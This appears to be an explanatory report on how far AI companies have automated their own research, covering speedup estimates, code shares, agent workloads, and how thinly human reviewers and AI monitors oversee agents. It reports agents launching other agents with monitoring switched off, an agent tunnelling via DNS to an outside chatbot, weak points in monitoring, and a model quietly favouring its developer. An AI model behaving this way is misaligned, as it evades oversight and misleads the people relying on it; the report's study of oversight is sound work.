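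Researchers can also do useful work while an AI waits for their reply. A researcher who thinks about a result for an hour before replying may notice that the experiment tested the wrong thing. Removing that hour shortens the session, but it can slow the research if the mistake is missed as a result.

Running agents in parallel has also made the gains harder to measure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had been timing software developers on tasks with and without AI. Recent models do speed developers up, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), but the timings became unreliable, partly because people now work with several agents at once, so an hour on one task no longer necessarily takes an hour of their attention.

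Human attention is still limited. Business Today also reports that the share of Claude sessions spent on setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, and that employees' meeting time rose by a median of 20%. People at Anthropic are evidently spending more of their day on decisions and coordination, as Amdahl's law would suggest once coding gets fast.

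### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic has also reported that in the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used this figure to estimate how much the rest of a researcher's job limits the benefit of faster coding. He presents the analysis as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

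Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding. If code and other work were useful only in fixed proportions, a researcher could at most double their output even if coding took no time, by moving all their time to the other work. Amdahl's law gives the same limit when half the work can be sped up. Researchers would also have no use for more than twice as much code. Since contributors produced eight times as much, Kwa concludes that the proportions can't be fixed. Researchers may be testing ideas in code that they would once have argued about or dropped.

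He then tries a standard formula from economics, in which each kind of work can partly stand in for the other:

research output = code^½ × other work^½

With eight times the code and the same amount of other work, output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Kwa calls this factor "researcher uplift". An uplift of 2.8 means AI helps as much as making researchers 2.8 times faster at everything.

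The estimate barely changes if the two kinds of work are harder to substitute for each other. In one version, coding has become about 23 times faster per hour, and researchers have cut it to roughly 17% of their time because their other work now limits their progress. The extra time for that other work keeps their uplift close to 2.8.

The weak point is the amount of code, because AI often writes more lines than a person would for the same function. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Researchers also now write programs that they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, some of them barely useful. Nate Rush, also at METR, suggested that after correcting for both effects, the real increase might be closer to 2.5 times. The same formula then gives an uplift of 1.6, compared with Kwa's central estimate of about 2.5.

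Rush's objection also weakens the case against a strict human bottleneck. If much of the extra code is of little value, people may be producing more than they have the time or ideas to use. An eightfold increase in code would then be consistent with a bottleneck.

### The queue for chips

Faster researchers don't speed up AI progress by the same factor, because they share a limited supply of computing power. Kwa borrows a rough rule from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

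speed of progress = research labor^0.55 × computing power^0.45

With computing power fixed, an uplift of 2.8 makes progress about 1.8 times as fast. Doubling the pace takes an uplift of about 3.5. A thousandfold increase in labor would make progress about 45 times as fast.

Pistillo and colleagues report that leading AI researchers estimate there would probably be less progress than there is now if all the most brilliant people in the world worked at one AI company but had a hundredth of its computing power. Under Greenblatt's rule, the company would need about 43 times as much research labor to make up for the lost computing power.

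If a company removes every human approval, its agents may then have to wait for experiments instead. This happens in the 72-hour case of the invented cycle, where removing the decision gained only a third. Agents can also loosen this limit by designing smaller experiments or making the same experiment run on fewer chips. In the invented cycle, that would shorten the experiment, so the human decision would take up a larger share of the remaining time. A decision that adds little delay today can become the main delay as the other steps get faster.

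### Human judgment in the feedback loop

So far, removing human decisions gives a one-time gain, but a software explosion needs progress to keep producing further progress. For Davidson and colleagues, this requires r to be above 1, meaning that each doubling of research input must more than double the quality of the software.

That condition assumes that AI does all the research. If people still have to make some of the decisions, part of the input stays roughly constant however good the software gets. The same kind of formula shows what this does:

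research input = AI labor^a × human decisions^(1 − a)

The exponent a is the weight of AI labor, and 1 − a is the weight of human judgment. If the number of human decisions stays fixed, doubling AI labor multiplies the research input by only 2^a, and progress accelerates only if a × r is greater than 1. With r at 1.2, the central estimate, a has to be above about 0.83, so the weight of human judgment has to be below about 17%. With r at 3.6, the top of the range, the limit on human judgment's weight rises to about 72%.

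In this formula, AI labor can partly make up for scarce human judgment, for example by running ten experiments where a good choice would have needed only one. If AI couldn't make up for it at all, research would soon go only as fast as people could make decisions, whatever the value of r. If AI could replace human judgment completely, a would be 1 and the original condition would apply again. Nobody has measured a. Its value probably differs between choosing a learning rate, where trying everything works well, and choosing what kind of model to build next, where each attempt may take months.

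AI can also increase the number of good decisions a person makes in a day, by helping them read faster, compare options and notice mistakes. As long as this help improves along with the software, human input grows too, and it limits research less than the formula suggests. But if people make more decisions just by accepting more of the AI's recommendations, the extra decisions no longer reflect human judgment.

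Davidson and colleagues point out that progress could become very fast without continuing to accelerate, if replacing people caused one large speedup and the feedback loop was then too weak to add to it. They think the pace could rise anywhere from twofold to a hundredfold during the changeover, which might take months or decades. A large enough increase would still count as an intelligence explosion. In that case, the main factor is how much of the schedule human decisions take up, and *a* hardly matters.

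### How much progress has sped up so far

The most thorough outside measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. METR's staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

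The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses give values from 1.1 to 2.9. When every developer's models are included, the figure is 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's early scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models are.

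METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic published earlier because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The blogger thezvi grants in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that the trend hasn't changed apart from a single jump in early 2026. METR also cautions, according to Infobae, that its index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

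AI's share of the acceleration is less certain. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Its staff guess that AI now accounts for about 80% of it, but they think other causes played a large part in late 2025. If they are right, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. This matches what Kwa's uplift implies after accounting for computing power, but both figures are too rough for the match to mean much.

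Progress has sped up before without automated research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a faster trend in three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Those models improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. A new technique can evidently double the pace on its own, so a doubling is weak evidence of automation unless someone has examined how the company does its research.

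According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated in informal Slack polls that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and an individual's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's. The estimate is compatible with an overall speed-up of 2, which Amdahl's law gives if 55% of the work goes 12 times faster and the rest doesn't change.

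METR had objected to a staff survey before, when Anthropic used one in its February 2026 risk report to support a more reassuring conclusion, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. In its review, METR criticized the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also complained that the report overlooked how much AI might speed up research before automating all of it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but because of other evidence. Its distrust of such surveys goes back to its 2025 trial, in which experienced developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

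Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster, and added that it's hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR's staff also disagreed among themselves, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

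Anthropic's figures give METR some support. In August, the company publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that the private version of that report gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

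People were still choosing the direction of the research during this acceleration. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them, and less by working entirely on its own, though METR saw signs that this may soon change. McCandlish summarizes the findings as showing that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. If METR is right, a company can therefore roughly double its pace without giving agents authority over its research program.

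Doubling the pace of research only shortens a year-long project to six months. To finish it in one month, the company would have to fit everything that remains, including training runs, waits for chips and human decisions, into a twelfth of the old schedule. A few decisions about direction could fit. If people spent one day choosing what to study for each month of work at the old pace, and everything else took no time, research could go about 30 times faster than before. If they also spent an hour for each working day of the old schedule deciding which experiment to run next, with the agents waiting, the limit would fall to about 8 times the old pace.

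METR saw no sign of a shortage of ideas, data or computing power that would stop further progress over the next twelve months. But its view of these limits changed several times as Anthropic gave it more information, and it isn't confident in its latest view.

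## How much research work and checking AI systems already do

By autumn 2026, people at Anthropic still chose the direction of the research, but AI agents wrote nearly all of the company's code and other AI systems did most of the safety monitoring.

The evidence comes almost entirely from Anthropic and OpenAI, which decide for themselves what to measure and publish. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organization RAND, found no systematic reporting on how much AI research is automated, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI's own ideas. Other developers provide even less evidence. Elon Musk's statement in March that people were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" as xAI improved its Grok models, reported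 in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, is hard to compare with other evidence.

### The code

Anthropic counts the lines of code that people and agents merge into its codebase and traces as many as it can to Claude. Claude's share was in the low single digits before the company released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025. Anthropic put it at over 80% in May 2026. By November it was over 90%, according to a company announcement that Pistillo and colleagues quote.

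The May figure is probably a little low. Anthropic's tracing misses some of Claude's lines, and the code not attributed to Claude includes some that other programs, not people, generated. Anthropic's leaders had already said publicly that Claude wrote 90% or more, but they were including scripts and experimental code. Because the November figure counts different code, comparing it with their 90% shows no growth.

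AI's share of the code can rise without people writing less. Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code as in 2024, so if Claude wrote 80% of it, the remaining fifth would still be 1.6 times the old total. Engineers probably aren't writing more than before, given the gaps in the tracing, and one employee told Anthropic that they hadn't written any code for about five months. But agents also take on work that nobody would otherwise have done, which raises their share without replacing anyone. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years.

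The code has to be good as well as plentiful. Many Anthropic staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by June 2026, though they didn't all agree.

### The quarter of the work that Claude leads

Anthropic also reports that the share of its AI R&D that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Work that Claude leads is at level AL4 on Epoch AI's scale, where people supervise.

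Pistillo and colleagues also quote Anthropic's figures that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and that Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any of the work Anthropic measured. Subtracting the 26% leaves at least 64% of the work at AL3, where people were still steering.

Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and a model might consistently overrate or underrate Claude's independence. That would distort the measured level of independence more than its growth. A bigger worry is where the rater draws the line between AL3 and AL4, because about two thirds of the work falls just below it. A slightly more generous reading of "leads" could move much of that work into AL4 at once.

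The average also doesn't show how the work is spread. Claude might lead about a quarter of the tasks in every project, or every task in a quarter of the projects and few elsewhere. Pistillo and colleagues warn that in the second case, people might only supervise whole lines of research, even though the company-wide figure looks moderate.

Anthropic also uses Claude to judge what share of Claude's coding sessions succeed. A session counts as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted and needed no corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic cautions that the rate can fluctuate when people change what they ask for.

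Some of Anthropic's other results are scored by a clock or a fixed formula, so they don't need a judge. In Anthropic's standard test of speeding up code that trains a small model, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The size of the gain depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was, so a real training run is unlikely to speed up 52 times. But every model gets the same test, and the improvement from one model to the next is large.

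Anthropic's project on whether a weak model can supervise a strong one also scored methods by how much of the gap between poor and ideal supervision they closed. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The AI agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour. Their method didn't carry over cleanly to models the size of those Anthropic sells, so the score overstates what the company could use.

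### Work that still needs a person

OpenAI tracks how often its agents finish the tasks that researchers give them, using a method described in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). An AI classifier assesses whether the agent succeeded and sorts tasks by how long a person would have needed. OpenAI leaves out sessions with uncertain outcomes. In the six months before the report, over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

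OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the November sequel, reports how often agents succeed without help. On tasks that take a person two to four hours, their unaided success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. Progress was fast, but in October people still had to help with, redo or give up on nearly two thirds of the longer tasks.

These results are hard to reconcile with the view of Pistillo and colleagues that companies are close to handing over execution completely. Their evidence includes Anthropic's code share and the use of AI to produce training data and reward signals. But an engineer can correct Claude five times, explain the problem again and then merge the result, and every line will count as Claude's. The code share leaves out that steering, while OpenAI's success rate reflects some of it. If execution means completing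 the task, not just writing the code, OpenAI's measure is more accurate, and by that measure companies are still a fair way from handing execution over completely.

It is also much less advanced in some kinds of work than in others. The table combines rates from OpenAI with two reported in the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

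| Task | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Creating environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models and serves them to users | 25% |

Agents are much better at watching a training run than at starting one, probably because they can watch a run by reading logs and reporting anything odd, while a single wrong setting can make a launch fail. The lowest rate is for programming the systems that serve a large model to many users, even though agents write most of the code in this field. Those systems are difficult to engineer, and delivering a working one without help is harder than writing the code.

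The success rates also have weaknesses. Assignments that look finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. A classifier could count such an assignment as a success if nobody had found the mistake yet. OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. The rates understate progress if researchers now delegate harder problems, but overstate it if they have learned not to delegate the ones agents usually fail.

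Some of OpenAI's evidence doesn't depend on a classifier. Several of its teams held office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main internal technical support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other channel staffed by people that now gets those questions instead. Researchers evidently get good enough answers from agents that they ask their colleagues less often.

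AI systems do less well in tests run outside the labs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test in which six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, tried real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees. Epoch AI studies AI and doesn't build frontier models, so its tasks differ from a lab's, and its researchers may be worse at directing agents than the people who build them.

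### Agents and their hours

About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. If all of them worked around the clock, they would work as many hours as 126,000 people working 40-hour weeks. This comparison overstates their working time, because agents in interactive sessions spend most of their time waiting for a reply, and the count may include those waiting agents.

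OpenAI instead measures hours, counting eight hours of continuous work by an agent as one agent workday. It compares the total with the workdays of its research staff, which includes project managers and people who build infrastructure. Until June 2026, agents worked fewer hours in total than people did. By mid-August, there were 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, and Pistillo and colleagues put the ratio at 5.7 for November.

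Much of this comes from people who run many agents at once. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, by mid-October more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents simultaneously, and over a tenth were running at least sixteen. When OpenAI introduced this measure in September, it counted the most agents each person ran at once on a given day, including agents started by other agents.

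Spending is even more uneven. At OpenAI's public prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. The researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. If hours are as uneven as spending, heavy users raise the ratio of 5.7, and the typical researcher directs far less agent work than that.

OpenAI also asked researchers what they would hypothetically give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Someone who would be equally willing to lose the agents or 40% of the team must think the agents make the remaining 60% about 1.7 times as productive.

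### Why volume isn't authority

The share of code that agents write and the number of agents in use don't measure how much agents are allowed to decide. Agents could write 90% of the code at two companies but have far more say in how the systems work at one than at the other. Engineers at one company might specify every function and read every line before merging it, while engineers at the other might name a goal in the morning and merge whatever the agents have produced by evening.

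The number of agents has a similar flaw as a measure of authority, since a manager can split one job among ten agents without granting any new permission. Authority can also grow without adding agents, as when a company lets the agent that speeds up its training code also start full training runs. The code share hardly changes in that case either.

The share of code written by AI also can't rise much above 90%, so it will barely change from its current level even if agents take over the rest of the research process.

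OpenAI has used Epoch AI's list of tasks to sort the text its coding agents produce by type of work. The amount of text grew in every category between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the total. This might mean that agents do very little planning, or only that plans are short. An agent's one-sentence recommendation that a company spend a month of computing power on a new kind of model would make up far less of the total than ten thousand lines of code for a tool that nobody uses.

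Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person would need 3,500 to 4,500 years of full-time reading to get through the 130 billion tokens that OpenAI's agents generated on the Navier–Stokes problem. A computer could check the resulting proof, but most research code comes with no such proof, so a person or an AI system has to review it.

### Who reviews the code

At Anthropic, a Claude reviewer checks every proposed change to the codebase for bugs and security flaws before anyone can merge it. The company tested the reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site.

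Anthropic's engineers and existing checks had already missed all of these bugs, so catching even a third of them would have been an improvement. The test is weaker evidence of how well the reviewer would check the code that Claude writes now. Anthropic's engineers wrote the old code, and a reviewer from the same model family as the author may overlook the mistakes that the author tends to make. Pistillo and colleagues raise this problem of shared blind spots for AI monitors in general.

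People still review code too, but agents now write it so fast that Anthropic calls human code review a new bottleneck. A tired reviewer with a long queue can approve code without really reading it. Anthropic acknowledges in one of its safety documents that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand". Agents also generate some of the data and environments that companies use to test new models, then summarize and analyze the results. A person who approves a new model based on those tests is therefore relying on AI for part of the evidence.

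### Fifty transcripts a week

AI systems also do nearly all the checking of agents' conduct. They read transcripts of what agents wrote and did, and flag signs of harm, such as an attempt to get around a security barrier or sabotage an experiment.

Anthropic doesn't publish how many transcripts its agents produce, but Pistillo and colleagues made a rough estimate from how many its monitor flags. The monitor flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand it checks, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week. People review about 50 of those, or one in every one to two million.

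This count of 50 covers only dedicated safety review. It excludes the checking engineers do when they read their own agents' output, correct the agents mid-task and reject bad work. The total amount of human checking is therefore much larger, though nobody has published a figure for it. But an engineer isn't a full substitute for a safety reviewer, because an engineer who gets a working program has little reason to read the transcript and discover, for example, that the agent used someone else's password.

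The estimate also covers only the internal platform that Anthropic's staff use most, and it counts every transcript equally. If the 30,000 agents produced all of these transcripts by working around the clock, the average transcript would cover three to six minutes of work, so many must be short tasks. Reviewers who concentrate on long and consequential sessions could be covering more of the work than the share of transcripts they review suggests.

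OpenAI's figures are higher but older. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from what the company published in March 2026 that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its coding agents' sessions went to people for review. OpenAI's agents have worked many more hours since then, so the share will have fallen unless the company expanded human review just as fast.

Nobody could read every transcript, so a small share isn't damning in itself. At five minutes each, Anthropic would need between 100,000 and 210,000 full-time reviewers. Reading only the flagged transcripts would take about 210 people, which would be expensive but possible. The figure of 50 therefore partly reflects a choice to let AI sort the flags.

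How well that choice works depends on the sorting. Suppose that each week agents sabotage something in 20 transcripts, and the monitor flags 100,000 transcripts, including 18 of those 20. If people picked 50 flagged transcripts at random each week, they would find one of the sabotaged ones about once every two years. To do better, they need another AI system to put the 18 near the top. At Anthropic, AI filters and summarizes the flagged transcripts before people see any. The company says it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the repeated summarizing or of the human review that follows.

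Companies have tested their automated monitors more seriously than their human reviewers. Apollo Research planted failures in real agent transcripts to see what two monitors, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, would miss. No company has published a similar test of its human reviewers, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for them as future work.

Monitors also can't flag activity they don't cover. OpenAI says it monitors its frontier models in "most" of the settings where it uses them, and some of its agents have launched other agents with monitoring switched off. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic also acknowledges simple ways to disable monitoring.

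### From the flag to the shutdown

A monitor can correctly flag an agent's behavior, but the agent doesn't stop until somebody acts on the flag. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent used DNS, the system that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use, to reach a chatbot outside the company. OpenAI's monitor flagged the behavior within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run 2.5 hours after that.

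If the flag took the full 15 minutes, the run continued for 168 minutes after the behavior began, including 150 minutes after a person started to look. Flagging the behavior instantly would have saved at most 15 minutes. Pistillo and colleagues infer from OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in that reviewers should either dismiss an alarm quickly or pause the agent within 30 minutes. By that standard, the shutdown took about five times as long as it should have. A reviewer has to work out whether an alarm is real and may hesitate to stop an expensive training run for nothing, and the agent can keep working while they decide.

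Anthropic's safety reviews are slower. Nearly all happen within a week of the transcript, or within a few days when a model is newly deployed. That is reasonable for spotting patterns of bad behavior but far too slow to interrupt an agent. To interrupt agents, companies have monitors that block an action before it happens. These usually block only that action, so the agent can keep looking for another way to do the same thing.

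A burst of alarms could make human review even slower. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags. At 50 reviews a week, people would need almost two years to clear them, though a company would surely find more reviewers in an emergency. This backlog would form only if the flags were serious enough for the AI filter to pass on to people. Anthropic's monitor already produces 5,000 flags in about eight hours of an ordinary week, and people never see most of them.

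The quickest remedy is to let AI systems stop suspicious runs or cut off an agent's access without asking anyone, and Pistillo and colleagues expect slow reviews to push companies to do this. It could have shortened the September incident from nearly three hours to minutes, but it would also let an AI system decide which research may continue.

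## How decisions about AI research pass to AI systems

An AI system that could stop suspicious runs on its own would hold a small part of authorization. As far as outsiders can tell, people still hold most of the rest. Pistillo and colleagues report that senior staff make the consequential go/no-go decisions, such as chief executives, chief scientists, safety committees and the "responsible scaling officers" who administer a company's safety policy. They also conclude from statements by OpenAI and Anthropic that people still set the broad direction of research. Sarma and colleagues found in October 2026 that no disclosed AI system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

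The word "disclosed" matters because an agent could be running its own small research program inside one of these companies without outsiders knowing. But OpenAI and Anthropic both publicize their progress toward automated research, so they would probably have announced a system that chose its own agenda.

Outsiders know less about mid-sized decisions. Epoch AI's list of research tasks includes several, such as which experiment to run next, whether to commit a lot of computing power to a project and which changes go into the main model. Anthropic publishes automation levels only as totals for all its research, so outsiders can't tell who makes any one of these decisions. Epoch AI's list also leaves out some decisions that matter for safety, such as whether to relax the monitoring of agents. A company could hand those decisions to AI systems without changing a measure based on the list.

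### What a quarter of the work can show

In their summary, Pistillo and colleagues make the bolder claim that companies are increasingly handing off high-level decisions, including safety assessments and deployment. They infer this from the rise to 26% in the share of work that Claude "leads" at Anthropic. The figure doesn't support the claim, because people still supervise that work and approve its results. An agent could lead every step of preparing a safety assessment while a committee still decided whether the model was safe enough to release.

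Pistillo and colleagues are more careful in the body of their report, where they call decision-making the least advanced part of handoff. They add in a note that when AI leads a task, people plausibly no longer make the detailed decisions on the way to the goal.

This weaker claim is probably right, but small decisions can still add up. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find out why a model got worse at mathematics after its last round of training. The agent decides which versions of the model to compare, which tests to trust and which explanations to drop because the evidence looks weak. It then recommends removing some of the training data, and the researcher approves. She makes the final decision without hearing about the explanations the agent dropped.

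### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information, so a manager can keep the right to decide and still lose control of the decision.

In their model, a manager and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is best. Some projects are so bad that a person who knows nothing would rather do none of them than pick one at random. If the manager learns which project is best for her, she chooses it. If only the subordinate has learned anything, he recommends the project he likes best, and the manager accepts as long as their interests overlap enough. The chance that the subordinate in effect decides is therefore:

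(1 − E) × e

Here E is the chance that the manager becomes informed, and e is the chance that the subordinate does. Suppose e is 80%. If the manager has time to inform herself about half of her decisions, the subordinate has real authority over 40% of them. If she can inform herself about only 5%, his share rises to 76%, although her formal powers haven't changed.

In this model, accepting the recommendation is the manager's best choice given what she knows. Aghion and Tirole also show that a subordinate gains real authority when the manager is overloaded or the decision is urgent. Both conditions are likely at a company with tens of thousands of agents.

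AI agents are easier to oversee than the subordinate in the model, but harder to trust. The paper's main argument for leaving employees alone is that people who expect their boss to overrule them stop looking for good projects. An AI agent probably won't lose interest, so a company can check its proposals as often as it likes, using only time and money. But the manager in the model can safely accept advice she can't check because she knows roughly how far her interests and the subordinate's overlap, and nobody can yet measure that overlap reliably for an AI agent.

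The manager could ask a second AI system to assess the first one's proposal. She regains some real authority if the second system finds something she can verify herself. But if she just accepts its verdict, real authority has only moved from one AI system to the other.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight of AI research as the degree to which a person understands the process and exercises informed control over it. Approving research without understanding it therefore doesn't count as oversight. Chan and colleagues expect automation to both harm and help this understanding. Researchers who stop doing hands-on work may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors, and faster research gives them less time to think. But agents record much more of what they do than human researchers, and automating routine work could free people to read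 those records.

### Four choices about a farm program

*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, published by Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin in October 2026, reports an Anthropic trial of how people make judgment calls when an AI agent does the analysis. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* defines judgment calls as decisions with more than one defensible answer.

The fullest account outside the company is Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*. The researchers recruited 61 analysts experienced in causal inference, the use of data to work out what causes what. Fifty worked with Claude Code, and eleven chose to work without an agent. Each analyst had to judge whether an advisory program for farms in a fictional cooperative was working and whether the cooperative should expand it.

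The analysts had to make four choices about method along the way:

- How to measure productivity, for example as harvest per hectare or harvest per unit of cost.
- How to compare results.
- Whether to estimate the effect for all the cooperative's farms or only for those in the program.
- How to weight the data.

For each choice between two reasonable options, the researchers tossed a virtual coin to decide which one the agent would favor. The agent argued for that option openly, and the researchers kept only the origin of its preference secret from the analysts. The agent had to present the data honestly and change its position if the evidence went against it.

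The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time on average. The rate was 92% for the productivity measure, 90% for the weighting, 82% for the method of comparison and 81% for the scope, according to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*. Without the agent's influence, it would have been about 50%, because the agent's option was picked by coin flip. If the analysts followed the agent in some decisions and agreed with it half the time in the rest, they followed it in 72% of decisions.

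Some analysts had stated a preference before the agent made its case. They switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other option and 6% of the time when it agreed with them. If the agent opposed them half the time, they would end up on its side in 77% of cases. That is lower than the overall average, so forming an opinion first may give some protection against the agent's influence, though these analysts may have been more confident to begin with.

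Mediafax reports that 77% of the analysts used the agent's arguments in at least one of their explanations, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% said that the arguments came from AI. In a questionnaire at the end, 52% said that the final recommendation reflected their own judgment more than the agent's. Obozrevatel reports that the agent had influenced this group about as much as it influenced those who acknowledged its leading role. Asking managers whether they still make their own decisions may therefore reveal little about whether they do.

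People misjudge other influences on their decisions too. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave real estate agents and students property listings with altered prices. The prices swayed both groups' valuations equally, but the students admitted it and the agents largely denied it.

The final recommendation in Anthropic's trial depended less on the AI. When the agent favored expanding the program to all farms, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it favored the alternative. With roughly 25 analysts in each group, the difference is four or five people, which chance could plausibly produce. By that stage the analysts had a numerical result to compare with a threshold of a 3–4% productivity gain. A clear threshold set in advance seems to make people harder to sway. But the agent had already influenced the choices that went into the calculation,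 so it could have affected the result without arguing about the recommendation.

### How far the trial reaches

The eleven analysts who worked without an agent chose to do so and had less experience on average, so they aren't a proper control group. Six of them made serious methodological errors, against three of the fifty who used Claude, and their median time was 90 minutes, compared with 65 minutes for the Claude users. The trial can't show how much of these differences was due to AI. The estimate of the agent's influence doesn't depend on these eleven analysts, because it comes from the coin tosses.

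The trial also covered only one task, as UA.News' *Analysts chose AI's position in 86% of cases* notes, and the researchers had deliberately strengthened the agents' preferences. An analyst who sees two defensible options and has no stake in a fictional cooperative loses little by taking the AI's advice. A chief scientist deciding on a training run has far more at stake and years of relevant knowledge, but may have less than an hour to decide. The 86% figure is good evidence that experts can hand over real authority without noticing, but it isn't an estimate of how often managers at AI companies do so.

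Models also have preferences that nobody assigned. When a user considering an investment in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst, Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability if the company was Anthropic than if it was OpenAI. It usually didn't disclose that the choice of company had influenced its estimate.

The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* reports the researchers' warning that such preferences could shape the direction of research even though nobody chose them. The effect could also spread across a company. If a hundred managers each ask a different colleague for advice, the colleagues' biases partly cancel out, but managers who all ask copies of the same model may all lean the same way.

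### Choosing the next experiment

If agents gain real authority over research, much depends on their ability to choose well, which researchers call "taste". *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. The paper introduces a test of experiment design and interpretation.

The test has eight problems from AI research, such as selecting data to train a language model or making a model resist hostile prompts. One agent, the Researcher, decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. Another, the Coder, writes the code, runs the experiments and reports back. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so differences in programming skill shouldn't affect the comparison. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing time on one H100, a chip widely used in AI research, and ends after 120 hours even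 if some computing time is left.

The researchers also hired 24 human experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Each spent 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field, then took the Researcher's role with the same Coder and budget. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the researchers compared the models with the best attempt.

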